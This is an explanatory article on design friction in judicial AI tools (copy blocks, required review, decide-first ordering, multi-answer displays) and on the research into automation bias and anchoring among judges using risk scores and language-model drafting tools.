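# Design friction in judicial AI tools and automation bias among judges

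## Judges, machine-written drafts and automation bias

Judicial AI tools are programs that help judges decide cases or write rulings. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Others use the same technology as chatbots to summarise case files and draft rulings. Judges keep the final say with both kinds of tool, but they may adopt the output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. One proposed remedy is design friction, which means deliberately making a tool take more effort to use so that judges think before relying on it. For instance, the tool might block them from copying a machine-written draft into a ruling.

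### What judges write, and who helps them

A judge who decides a case issues a ruling, such as rejecting a claim or sentencing a defendant to two years in prison, and often gives written reasons for it. These reasons explain to the losing side why it lost, give an appeal court something to examine, and guide later cases where precedent is binding. But Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions come without a detailed explanation, or without any. According to *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, nine US states let their intermediate appeal courts decide cases without issuing anything in writing.

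Judges rarely do all the work alone. Many American judges have law clerks, usually recent law graduates, who research the law and write first drafts. Some courts also employ research attorneys, staff lawyers who prepare memos on incoming cases. The parties' lawyers, who are less neutral, also help. A judge may ask one side to submit a proposed order, which she can sign, amend or reject. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) distinguishes "writer judges", who compose their own drafts as laypeople imagine judges do, from "editor judges", who revise what their clerks produce.

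Judges have long signed text that others drafted, and an AI drafting tool takes over a job that clerks already do. But a judge can ask a clerk why a sentence is there, and a competent clerk will have read the case it cites.

### Writing as a test of the decision

Lawyers have long believed that writing out the reasons for a decision catches bad decisions. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, told judges in its manual on opinion writing that "in the writing lies the test of the thinking that underlies it". Liu (2018) tested this belief experimentally in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* An earlier dissertation version of the work discusses the judges' saying that an opinion sometimes "won't write". In such cases, a judge who has settled on a result is supposed to find that the argument for it fails on paper, and then change the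 reasoning or even the outcome. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge quoted in the dissertation, thought that judges who leave the writing to others lose this check.

According to the dissertation, Liu recruited 145 serving judges in Zhejiang province, China, in 2016. They read about a woman who chased the men who had just robbed her, hit their motorcycle with her car and fatally injured one of them. They had to say whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter. Half of the judges also learned that she was an official and that the stolen cash was a bribe, facts that had no legal bearing on the question.

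The bribe made a large difference among judges who decided straight away. Their average sentence was 2.04 years with that detail and 0.74 years without it. Among judges who had to write their reasons first, the averages were 0.96 and 0.62 years. A third group wrote nothing but had to wait one minute before deciding, and their averages were almost the same as the writers', at 0.98 and 0.65 years. Writing also lowered judges' stated confidence from about 72% to 64%.

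Each condition had only about two dozen judges or fewer. Writing's reduction of the bribe's effect was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the pause's was just short of significance even at that level. The pause also had no visible effect on the gap in conviction rates, as opposed to sentences. More reassuringly, in a companion case, a thief's earlier conviction, which Chinese law directs judges to take into account, added roughly a year to the sentence whether or not judges wrote first. Writing therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact but not the relevant one.

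In the published article, Liu also tested what happens when judges have someone else write their reasons, as they do with clerks, and found that delegation reinforced the bias. The experiment did not involve a machine, but a judge who receives finished reasons from a program is in much the same position.

A fair amount of evidence weighs against the belief that writing out reasons curbs bias. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. Legally irrelevant traits of the defendant changed the affirmance rate by 45 percent, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the traits. As Liu notes, these judges wrote their reasons only after reaching a verdict, so the order may explain part of the difference. Liu and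 Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result.

Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, argues that writing can make some decisions worse. When a good judgment depends on weighing many things that are hard to put into words, having to justify it draws attention to whatever is easy to say. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Writing may also change what judges decide. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, a page on one scholar's research there, reports that judges who give written reasons stick more closely to formal rules and rely less on their sense of fairness, which not everyone would consider an improvement. The safest reading is that writing before deciding can reduce the effect of some irrelevant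 influences, and that reasons written afterwards are weak evidence of how the judge reached the decision.

### Risk scores and drafting tools

The two families of judicial software need separate treatment, because they hand the judge different things.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on the instruments that produce these scores. The best known in the United States are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Most of these instruments use fairly old-fashioned statistics, though people often call them artificial intelligence. The PSA adds up points for nine factors. Its designers seem to have set the points with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and then rounded them to whole numbers. The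 company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest a similar weighted sum.

Such a model outputs a probability, and somebody must set the thresholds that turn it into categories such as "high risk". This is a choice about values, because lowering a threshold means detaining more people who would have done no harm, while raising it means releasing more people who will do harm.

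Researchers usually report the accuracy of the scores as the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend (or miss court) above a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Scores with this accuracy are useful, but they are wrong often enough that a judge should not follow them blindly.

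A drafting tool uses a large language model to write summaries, memos or draft rulings. The model has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes a draft by repeating that prediction. Because it produces likely text rather than looking things up, it can cite a case that never existed, complete with plausible parties, a court and a year. Many legal tools therefore retrieve real documents first and give them to the model along with the question. This reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, since the search can return the wrong case and the model can misdescribe the right one.

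A judge given a risk score still has to work out what it means for the person in front of her and, where the law requires it, explain the result, whereas a draft ruling already includes the explanation. If writing a ruling does test the judge's decision, a tool that saves her the writing can also remove that test.

Failures are also easier to detect in risk scores than in drafted opinions, because courts can see whether a released defendant turns up for trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the lack of a comparable measure of whether an opinion is legally correct as a reason for concentrating on risk scores. Research on scores is consequently much more developed, and its findings do not necessarily apply to drafts.

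### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistakes.

A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a judge signs a ruling that relies on a precedent the drafting tool invented. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a tool's summary of an appeal leaves out the argument that the police had no warrant, a judge who reads only the summary will not rule on that argument. Omission errors are probably harder for outsiders to catch, because the ruling contains no citation they could check.

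People make commission errors in different ways. Some never check the other evidence. Some check it, see the conflict and explain it away in the machine's favour. Others look at the contradictory information without taking it in. A tool that makes a judge open the case file addresses the first problem but may not help with the other two.

Anchoring is separate from automation bias, though the two often occur in the same settings. In anchoring, a first number or answer influences a later judgment, even when it is arbitrary. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked students what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%, though nobody thought the wheel was a source of information about the United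 Nations. Because anchoring doesn't require trust in the source, a suggested sentence could influence even a judge who thinks the software is rubbish.

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring information that fits what one already believes. Unlike automation bias, it starts from the judge's own view rather than the machine's output. The two can reinforce each other, since a judge who already suspects that a defendant is dangerous has little reason to question a high risk score.

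Justified trust in a tool is not a bias. If a tool has been right 99 times in 100 on some routine matter and a full check takes an hour, checking only a sample may be sensible, because the time saved can outweigh the occasional missed mistake. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make mistakes with computer support and so lead to remedies that miss the cause. A single bad ruling is therefore weak evidence that the judge was biased. Better evidence comes from comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none, or from showing that a judge disregarded contrary evidence in front of her.

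The opposite error is under-reliance, which means ignoring machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's model, the program predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The judge has those facts too, but is also influenced by information the program lacks, such as signs of remorse, and by noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's irritating manner. Overriding the machine's recommendation improves the prediction when the judge relies on the extra information and harms it when the judge is responding to noise. The two kinds of override look identical from the outside, so a measure against automation bias that makes judges depart from the machine more often will look like a success even if it has only replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

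### From cockpits to courts

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her group at the University of Illinois worked with Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, to study what happens when crews use computers that monitor the aircraft and recommend actions. Airlines and manufacturers had introduced these aids to reduce human error. The researchers suspected that the aids also created new errors, and they called the cause automation bias.

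*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. Students without the aid outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. The participants were novices doing a simplified task, so the result cannot show how an experienced professional would behave.

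Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots trained on cockpits with computer displays. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found that pattern only after the fact, and it may just mean that careful pilots are also the ones who feel responsible. Still, the study casts some doubt on whether a formal duty to review will be enough to prevent automation bias among judges. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason for caution about a judge's own account of what she checked.

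Researchers later extended the idea of automation bias from autopilots to AI in general. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats it as a safety problem in its own right, with harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Measurements from cockpits or clinics therefore cannot establish how strong the bias is in courtrooms. If the interface matters, the people who design court software have some control over the problem.

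### Design friction

Design friction is effort or delay that designers build into a tool on purpose so that the user thinks before acting. In a judicial tool it can take several forms:

- Export restriction lets the judge read machine-written text but not copy or download it into a ruling.
- Forced transcription makes the judge retype or rewrite machine-written text before using it.
- Required review is a step that the judge must complete, and that the system usually records, before a draft can become a ruling.
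- Decide-first ordering has the judge record a decision before seeing the machine's output.
- A waiting period holds the decision back for a fixed time, like the one-minute pause in Liu's experiment.

Some general research supports design friction. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which slow, deliberate thinking counteracted anchoring on a first suggestion and the preference for confirming information. They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A court tool that makes a draft tedious to amend and easy to approve would therefore put the friction in the wrong place.

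## How friction is meant to make judges think, and what it costs

Software designers usually try to remove friction. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that removing it for efficiency causes hidden social harms. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise describes settings where a deliberate delay helps people reflect instead of acting automatically. In a court, however, friction is useful only if it leads the judge to do something that could expose a mistake, such as opening a case cited in a draft, and friction features differ a good deal in how well they do this.

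### Blocking copying and forcing retyping

Under an export restriction, a judge has to type any passage she wants to use from the machine's draft into her own document. This should reduce commission errors, because she cannot paste in ten pages she has not read. Writing the ruling sentence by sentence also gives her more chances to stop at a case she does not recognise.

Forced transcription is based on the belief that writing tests a person's thinking. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, applies the same belief to lawyers who use AI.

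The belief is about composing, though, and a judge who retypes a draft is copying. *Typing expertise in a large student population* describes an influential theory that skilled typists use one mental process to retrieve words and another, automatic one to strike the keys. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, people who type with ten fingers reported paying less attention to the screen when copying than when composing. Neither is a measure of how well typists understand what they copy, and the second relies on self-reports. Still, a fast typist might reproduce an invented precedent without thinking about it. Requiring the judge to rewrite the passage in her own words would make this harder, but software cannot easily distinguish a thoughtful paraphrase from a lazy one.

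Retyping also comes too late to prevent anchoring, because the judge has already seen the machine's proposed sentence or outcome. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher that sells AI tools to courts, warns lawyers that an AI first draft is especially easy to anchor on because it looks like something a lawyer would write. It advises them to ask for several ways of framing the problem before asking for any draft.

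A judge who faithfully retypes a draft also reproduces its omissions. She can easily get around an export block by photographing the screen and having her phone convert the picture to text, or by asking a public chatbot for a similar draft.

### Required review

A court can tell judges to check AI-written drafts. Los Angeles court officials have done roughly this with a drafting program called Learned Hand, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. The instruction becomes design friction when the software blocks the ruling's release until the judge has completed the check. She might have to open every cited case, tick a box beside each one and sign, while the system records who did what and when. If she reads the cases, this should catch invented precedents and misquotations.

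Utah's search warrants show that judges can complete a compulsory step with little reading, though no AI was involved. Police there apply through an electronic system, and a judge must approve the application before they can search. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used the system's time stamps to study more than 33,000 applications. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten warrants within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search that let police enter without knocking. The officer's statement was nearly 2,700 words long, so finishing it in that time would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute.

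Another judge spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone. The form described the phone where it should have identified a person or place, and the judge apparently reused the prefilled text. The resulting warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without specifying whose. The mistake was probably harmless, but a required review is meant to catch such mistakes.

De Figueiredo and colleagues do not know how many applications deserved approval or how long a proper review takes. Judges rejected some applications, so they were not signing everything blindly. The software also does not fully explain the haste. In a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, long before electronic warrants were common, the median proceeding lasted two minutes and 12 seconds. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the new research contained some inaccuracies.

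The time stamps were still valuable because they let outsiders discover how short the reviews were. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted to go further and make judges explain in writing why they had approved a warrant. If Liu's experiment applies here, judges should write the explanation before they approve the warrant.

The wording of a draft can also weaken the judge's review. *AI Drafting Support and the Review Gate*, an article by the software vendor VIDIZMO, points out that some tools imitate a judge's earlier writing. This saves her editing time, but text that sounds like her own is harder to read critically.

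Even a conscientious reviewer can miss what a draft leaves out. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge who writes often about AI, gives an example in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*. He had a legal research tool verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before writing a neutral memo with no recommended result. The memo was careful and had no obvious fabrications, but his law clerk then told him that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Checking every sentence of the memo against its source would not have revealed this. Schlegel could add a check for mootness, but it would only help in future moot cases.

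### Deciding first, and waiting

Under decide-first ordering, the machine's number or conclusion cannot anchor the judge's first decision, because she has not seen it yet. If the output then differs from her decision, she has a reason to look again. She may also catch omissions in the output, because she has read the file herself.

Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, sets out a ten-phase routine along these lines:

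- The judge or her staff first read the briefs and the record and do some legal research, without AI.
- The tool then writes a memo that takes no position, and they test it by asking for the strongest argument on each side.
- The tool drafts a ruling only after the court has settled on a position.
- Near the end, a person checks the citations and compares every factual statement with the record.

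The routine is a guide and a checklist that no software enforces, so it depends on self-discipline. It is only partly decide-first, because the judge sees the machine's memo before taking a final position, and the memo could influence that position.

In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes that software include "checkpoints" that pause the judge at a few important moments. One would record the judge's leaning after a first reading and show it to her again later. If her final analysis matched it exactly, she would have to consider whether she had tested her instinct or merely defended it. Another would have her frame the legal issue before the system offered anything, then show her version next to the parties' versions. If hers followed one side's brief almost word for word, she might have anchored on that brief.

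Braswell already uses standing instructions to make her tools pause in this way, and says they work imperfectly. She also admits that a badly built checkpoint could harden a judge's first instinct, or leave her falsely believing she has dealt with her bias. Storing first impressions also raises a privacy problem because they record how a judge deliberates, and Braswell wants them to have the same protection as her notes and draft opinions.

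Deciding first does little good if the judge then uses the tool to back up her decision. Schlegel observes in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a language model tends to build an argument around whatever conclusion the prompt implies. A judge who types "draft a ruling denying the motion" will get reasons for denying it, whether or not good ones exist. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez sometimes decides first and then has AI draft the ruling when he knows the area of law well. His expertise gives him some protection, but the draft is unlikely to show him that he was wrong.

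This risk is lower if the judge writes the ruling herself and then has the machine look for mistakes. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, the English appeal judge Colin Birss says that AI tools can check a judgment in seconds. The judge still tests her reasoning by writing it out, but she saves no drafting time.

Requiring judges to decide before they see the AI's output can also become a formality. A judge in a hurry can enter any answer to unlock the output, just as she can tick a box without reading it.

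A waiting period requires less of a judge. It is meant to give her time to reconsider an impulsive judgment, as judges may have done during the one-minute pause in Liu's experiment. But a pause gives her no new information. If she doesn't know that a precedent is invented, she won't find out unless she uses the time to look it up, and she may well spend it on something else.

### Linked sources and side-by-side answers

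Some displays make checking easier instead of making approval harder. In one version, each sentence of a draft links to the passage that supposedly supports it, so the judge can click on a claim about the evidence and see the relevant page of the transcript. This helps her catch fabricated quotations and misread documents. It fails when she takes the link as proof without clicking it, or when the source is real but doesn't support the sentence. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites an evaluation in which leading AI legal research products produced false information 17 to 33 percent of the time, despite claims that retrieving real documents would end invented authorities. Newer versions may be more accurate.

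Another kind of display shows several answers to the same question side by side. If they conflict, the judge learns that the first one depended partly on chance, but if they agree, she may trust them more than she should.

In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in detail for displays of this kind and against the ordinary chat window, which gives the user a single answer from a single model. Models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the next time, but the window doesn't show this. It also makes repeated questioning tedious and leaves a poor record of what the user did. They add that a single answer can anchor a judge. Their complaint would apply even to a very good model, since no model is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

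One proposal is to give courts "AI-resilient" interfaces, which help people notice a model's factual mistakes or unsuitable choices and recover from them easily. For example, software can darken the most important words in a long document instead of replacing it with a summary, so the reader can skim those words and still see the rest. When the model cannot confidently pick out the important parts, the program shows all the text in the same shade. In some experiments, participants using such aids read up to 30% faster. Another program, CorpusStudio, helps writers by retrieving comparable sentences from earlier documents, but does not write any text for them.

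### Snell and Deleon

Nielsen and colleagues test their argument on two 2024 opinions by Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, he considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. After hours of thought and checking dictionaries that didn't help, he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the court's result, he wrote that both models' answers suggested the work might be landscaping, though Bard's was less definite. The answers did not determine the outcome because the court decided the case on another ground.

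Google had replaced Bard with a newer model, Gemini, about three months before the opinion came out. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues put the trampoline question to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 ten times each. They used ChainForge, an open-source program that can send a question repeatedly to several models and save the questions and answers in one file. Eight of GPT-4's answers were yes and the other two leaned towards yes. All ten of Gemini's answers leaned towards no, and most included the statement that such a trampoline is "generally not considered 'landscaping'". A judge who consulted only one of these products would have formed a clear impression that depended on which one it was.

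The rerun shows that Newsom's evidence was fragile, and a display with several answers would probably have revealed this kind of fragility. His single answer from Bard may have been unusual, or Google's newer model may differ from the old one, so the rerun cannot show what Bard would have produced if he had asked it ten times.

In *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom was more thorough. The issue was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier under the federal sentencing guidelines. Newsom asked each of three models ten times for the phrase's ordinary meaning. He found that the answers shared a "common core" idea that restraint requires tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with a device. Precedent controlled the result, and he wrote separately to urge the court to reconsider that precedent.

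This time the rerun supported him. Nielsen and colleagues again collected 30 answers, nearly 2,000 words in all, and used an algorithm to group sentences with similar wording and a similar position in the answer. All 30 contained a sentence from the group that defines restraint as limiting movement by physical means. The same core definition appeared when they increased the sample to 100. But several of Gemini's answers counted locking someone in a room as restraint, while GPT-4's examples were mostly handcuffs, ropes and holding a person down.

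Newsom had suggested that consistent answers would make it more likely that a model had found the correct meaning. Nielsen and colleagues reply that consistency is a sign of precision, not accuracy, just as a broken scale can show the same wrong weight every morning. They also cite research in which consistent but wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs. A display that makes agreement among models more visible could therefore increase automation bias when every model makes the same mistake.

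The reruns show what Newsom could have seen with a different tool, but not whether he would have reasoned differently. The authors also help to build some of the software they recommend. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more cautious about how far to extend the use of models. It separates consulting a model about language from having one draft decisions, which it does not recommend.

### Hard cases

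Nielsen and colleagues' most worrying suspicion is that judges will consult chatbots mostly when a question is hard to decide and other methods have failed, rather than when the work is merely tedious. This would resemble a selection effect in litigation. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes that reach judgment are not typical of disputes in general, because people tend to settle the clear ones. When a question is hard, the judge has no firm view against which to check the chatbot's answer, and the model may be unstable too.

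The paper has no direct evidence that judges rely on AI more when they are uncertain. It cites a laboratory study in which people planning trips turned to AI more when they were uncertain, and research on child protection workers who relied more on an algorithm in uncertain cases. Newsom's two opinions are weak support, because he may have picked difficult cases to show what the method could do. Rodriguez's habit of using AI where he already knows the law suggests the opposite, though he is only one judge. The paper also mentions evidence that a model's performance may not depend on how difficult the legal question is.

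Nielsen and colleagues worry that an undecided judge who consults a model will anchor on its answer. They would discourage judges from turning to a model because other methods have left them unsatisfied. If they are right, it is risky to ask a model for the strongest arguments on both sides, a step that other scholars recommend and Schlegel includes in his routine. Schlegel also advises beginners to start with issues where they already know the answer, which would avoid the problem while they learn.

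### Should courts block copying?

Few people have argued directly about export blocks or forced retyping in courts, but the broader debate about friction contains most of the relevant arguments. Schlegel, in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem*, comes closest to defending these measures. He describes lawyers and judges who "click, paste, and file", and writes, "Maybe the solution is more friction." He suggests systems that require users to verify sources before submission and that flag invented citations as they appear, whereas an export block would target the pasting itself. Liu's finding that delegating the reasons reinforced bias also gives some support to making judges do their own writing.

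A contributor to the Daily Journal argues that AI drafts deserve no special suspicion, since nobody calls it an abdication when judges sign their clerks' drafts. A court that blocks judges from copying an AI draft but lets them copy a clerk's needs a reason. Reasonable ones exist, such as a clerk's ability to notice that a case is moot, but they depend on the AI being worse than a clerk in some way that matters.

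Vendors also object to friction. In promoting CoCounsel to courts, Thomson Reuters says that staff should not have to duplicate work or leave their usual systems. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but people do make errors when they copy text between programs by hand, and these can be serious, such as a wrong digit in a damages award.

Nielsen and colleagues raise a better objection. They suspect that Newsom did not repeat his questions in *Snell* partly because it was too laborious to do so in a chat window and then copy the answers into an appendix by hand. They praise ChainForge for letting users export everything to a spreadsheet. A complete ban on export would make the AI's answers harder to archive and leave outsiders with less to examine.

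These positions can be reconciled. A court could let the judge save her full exchange with the AI tool to a permanent record but prevent her from pasting it into the ruling. This would make the tool's text harder to adopt and easier to check.

### The price of a caught mistake

An invented example shows how the costs and benefits interact. The expected number of missed errors is:

Missed errors = drafts × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

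Suppose a court handles 100 drafts, 8% of which contain one serious error each, and judges normally catch 40% of these errors. They miss 100 × 0.08 × 0.6 = 4.8 errors. The court then adds friction that takes 20 minutes per draft and raises the detection rate to 70%, which reduces the number missed to 2.4. The extra work comes to about 33 hours, or about 14 hours for each additional error caught.

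| Invented scenario | Errors missed | Extra time | Time per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 4.8 | None | – |
| Friction, and everyone complies | 2.4 | About 33 hours | About 14 hours |
| A quarter of drafts move to an unapproved tool | 4.2 | 25 hours | About 42 hours |
| Everyone complies, but habit lowers detection to 50% | 4.0 | About 33 hours | About 42 hours |

Fourteen hours is worth spending to catch an error that would keep someone in prison for an extra month, but not one that the losing party would have spotted the next morning. Courts also have to find the time. R Street Institute, a US think tank, refers to staff shortages in 68 percent of state courts, and slower rulings burden the people waiting for them.

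In the third scenario, some judges find the approved tool irritating and move 25 drafts to another one. That tool makes serious errors twice as often, and because it has no friction, judges still catch only 40% of them. The court misses 2.4 errors in those 25 drafts and 1.8 in the other 75. If a third of the drafts moved, the benefit of friction would disappear, and beyond that the friction would do more harm than good. Judges do know about the alternatives. Minnesota Lawyer reports a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one popular AI tool in their work. The survey does not show how many would switch to avoid a tedious step.

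The last row shows habituation. Judges still spend the 20 minutes, but after a few months they go through the steps without much thought, and the court gets only a third of the benefit. One response is to interrupt people less often. Braswell thinks a system that comments on everything would make the important checkpoints easy to miss, and that a good checkpoint should take seconds. She also expects resistance from the market, because "checkpoints add friction that metrics punish". Schlegel suggests that trained users could be allowed to turn friction off. That would save time, but experienced users can still make mistakes, as the professional pilots in the early automation studies did.

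The error rate matters as much as the detection rate. If only 1% of drafts contained a serious error, the same friction would take judges about 111 hours for each additional error caught, even if they always complied. A court therefore has good reason to require the slow steps for sentencing decisions and contested rulings, but not for routine scheduling orders.

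## Laboratory experiments on deference and on slowing people down

Design friction is justified only if judges would otherwise rely too heavily on a machine, and if slowing them down helps. Psychologists have run experiments on both questions. Their evidence is strongest on the narrower question of whether an irrelevant number can sway a judge. It is weaker on how friction affects professionals, because they have mostly tested it on members of the public.

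### Judges and stray numbers

For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 US federal magistrate judges short problems, each designed to trigger a known error of reasoning. One problem tested anchoring by asking how much the judges would award in damages. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it did not involve more than $75,000, the threshold for federal courts to hear some lawsuits. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers call the motion frivolous, so the $75,000 figure gave the judges almost no information about what the claim was worth.

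An irrelevant number in a motion lowered the judges' awards. According to the legal blog Above the Law, the 66 judges who never saw the motion awarded $1.25 million on average, while the 50 who had to rule on it awarded $882,000, about $368,000 (29%) less.

The judges did somewhat better than lay people on two of the five problems. One tested whether they reacted differently to the same choice described as a gain or as a loss. The other tested whether they confused the chance of seeing some evidence if a person is guilty with the chance that the person is guilty given that evidence. They had no advantage on the anchoring problem.

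The same researchers later tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports that judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. Judges also awarded more compensation after learning that the law capped it. A plaintiff's remark about an award on a court TV show and the order in which judges received criminal cases also influenced them.

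The effect of using months or years matters for software because someone has to choose which unit a sentencing screen shows. An export block or review step would not correct a poor choice.

Rachlinski and colleagues also think a judge constructs a figure on the spot from whatever is around her, rather than starting with a settled figure that outside influences then distort. If so, even a decision she makes before seeing the machine's figure will reflect the previous case and the layout of the form.

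These problems were short, and a judge with a full file might be harder to sway. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, used a more realistic task. They gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and set the prison sentence. A computer logged which documents each judge used. The experiment randomly varied how far a precedent favoured the defendant, how sympathetic the defendant was, and whether the judge saw a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor.

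The precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated to be smaller than that of either the anchor or the defendant's irrelevant traits. When Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors for an earlier and much smaller version of the experiment, which had 32 judges, the professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's traits. The comparison between the anchor and the precedent is a little less alarming than it sounds, because even a weak anchor could have a larger effect than this precedent did.

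None of these anchors came from a machine. A risk score or a suggested sentence deserves a judge's attention much more than a frivolous motion does, so it would be surprising if it had no influence on her. But a good prediction should influence her, so influence alone doesn't show automation bias. To show that, researchers have to test what people do when the machine is wrong.

### Deference to risk scores

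Laboratory research has found less deference to risk scores than their critics feared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice.

The design may have kept that figure low. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants first predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, then saw the program's prediction and answered again. They also knew that the program was right only 68% of the time, which is a fairly good reason to stick with one's own answer. The study was in effect an experiment on decide-first ordering, but it had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

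Green and Chen (2019) found signs of too little deference rather than too much. Participants with algorithmic advice made better predictions than those without it but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have been more accurate if they had deferred more.

Average deference can also hide differences between cases. In a related experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, Green and Chen found that people agreed with the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. The same person can therefore over-rely on a score in one case and ignore it in the next, depending on whether it fits a prejudice. Friction that applies equally to every case does not specifically address this bias.

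Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores. But Agudo and colleagues cite a study of computer-assisted prescribing in which errors rose by 56.9% when the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. A drug warning and a probability of reoffending are different kinds of advice, and it isn't clear which a draft ruling more closely resembles.

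### A human judge against a machine

People might discount a recommendation because it comes from a machine, which would make friction less necessary. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, looked for this effect in Japan, where citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together.

In two online experiments, participants played the part of a juror, read about a killing and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). They also read recommendations from a veteran judge and from an AI system trained on case law. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped. If people favoured the human's advice, the first group should have chosen harsher sentences.

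The researchers expected this mainly in cases that called for sympathy, so they wrote two versions of each story. In the first experiment, a woman strangled her husband either to escape his regular violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man killed his mother either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave the house.

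Sympathy made a large difference. The average was 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other wife, and 3.64 and 5.98 for the two sons. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference in either experiment, even in the sympathetic cases.

Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may defer equally to both recommendations, but their design cannot establish that. The study had no control group that decided without recommendations. Because the two recommendations always pointed in opposite directions, someone who ignored both would answer much like someone who relied on both heavily and equally.

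The researchers also excluded anyone who answered at least one of three simple questions about the story incorrectly. This removed more than half of the participants in each experiment, leaving 787 of 1,735 in the first and 860 of 1,731 in the second. It is a sensible way to remove people who click through a survey for the reward, but careless readers may also be the most inclined to accept a recommendation without further thought.

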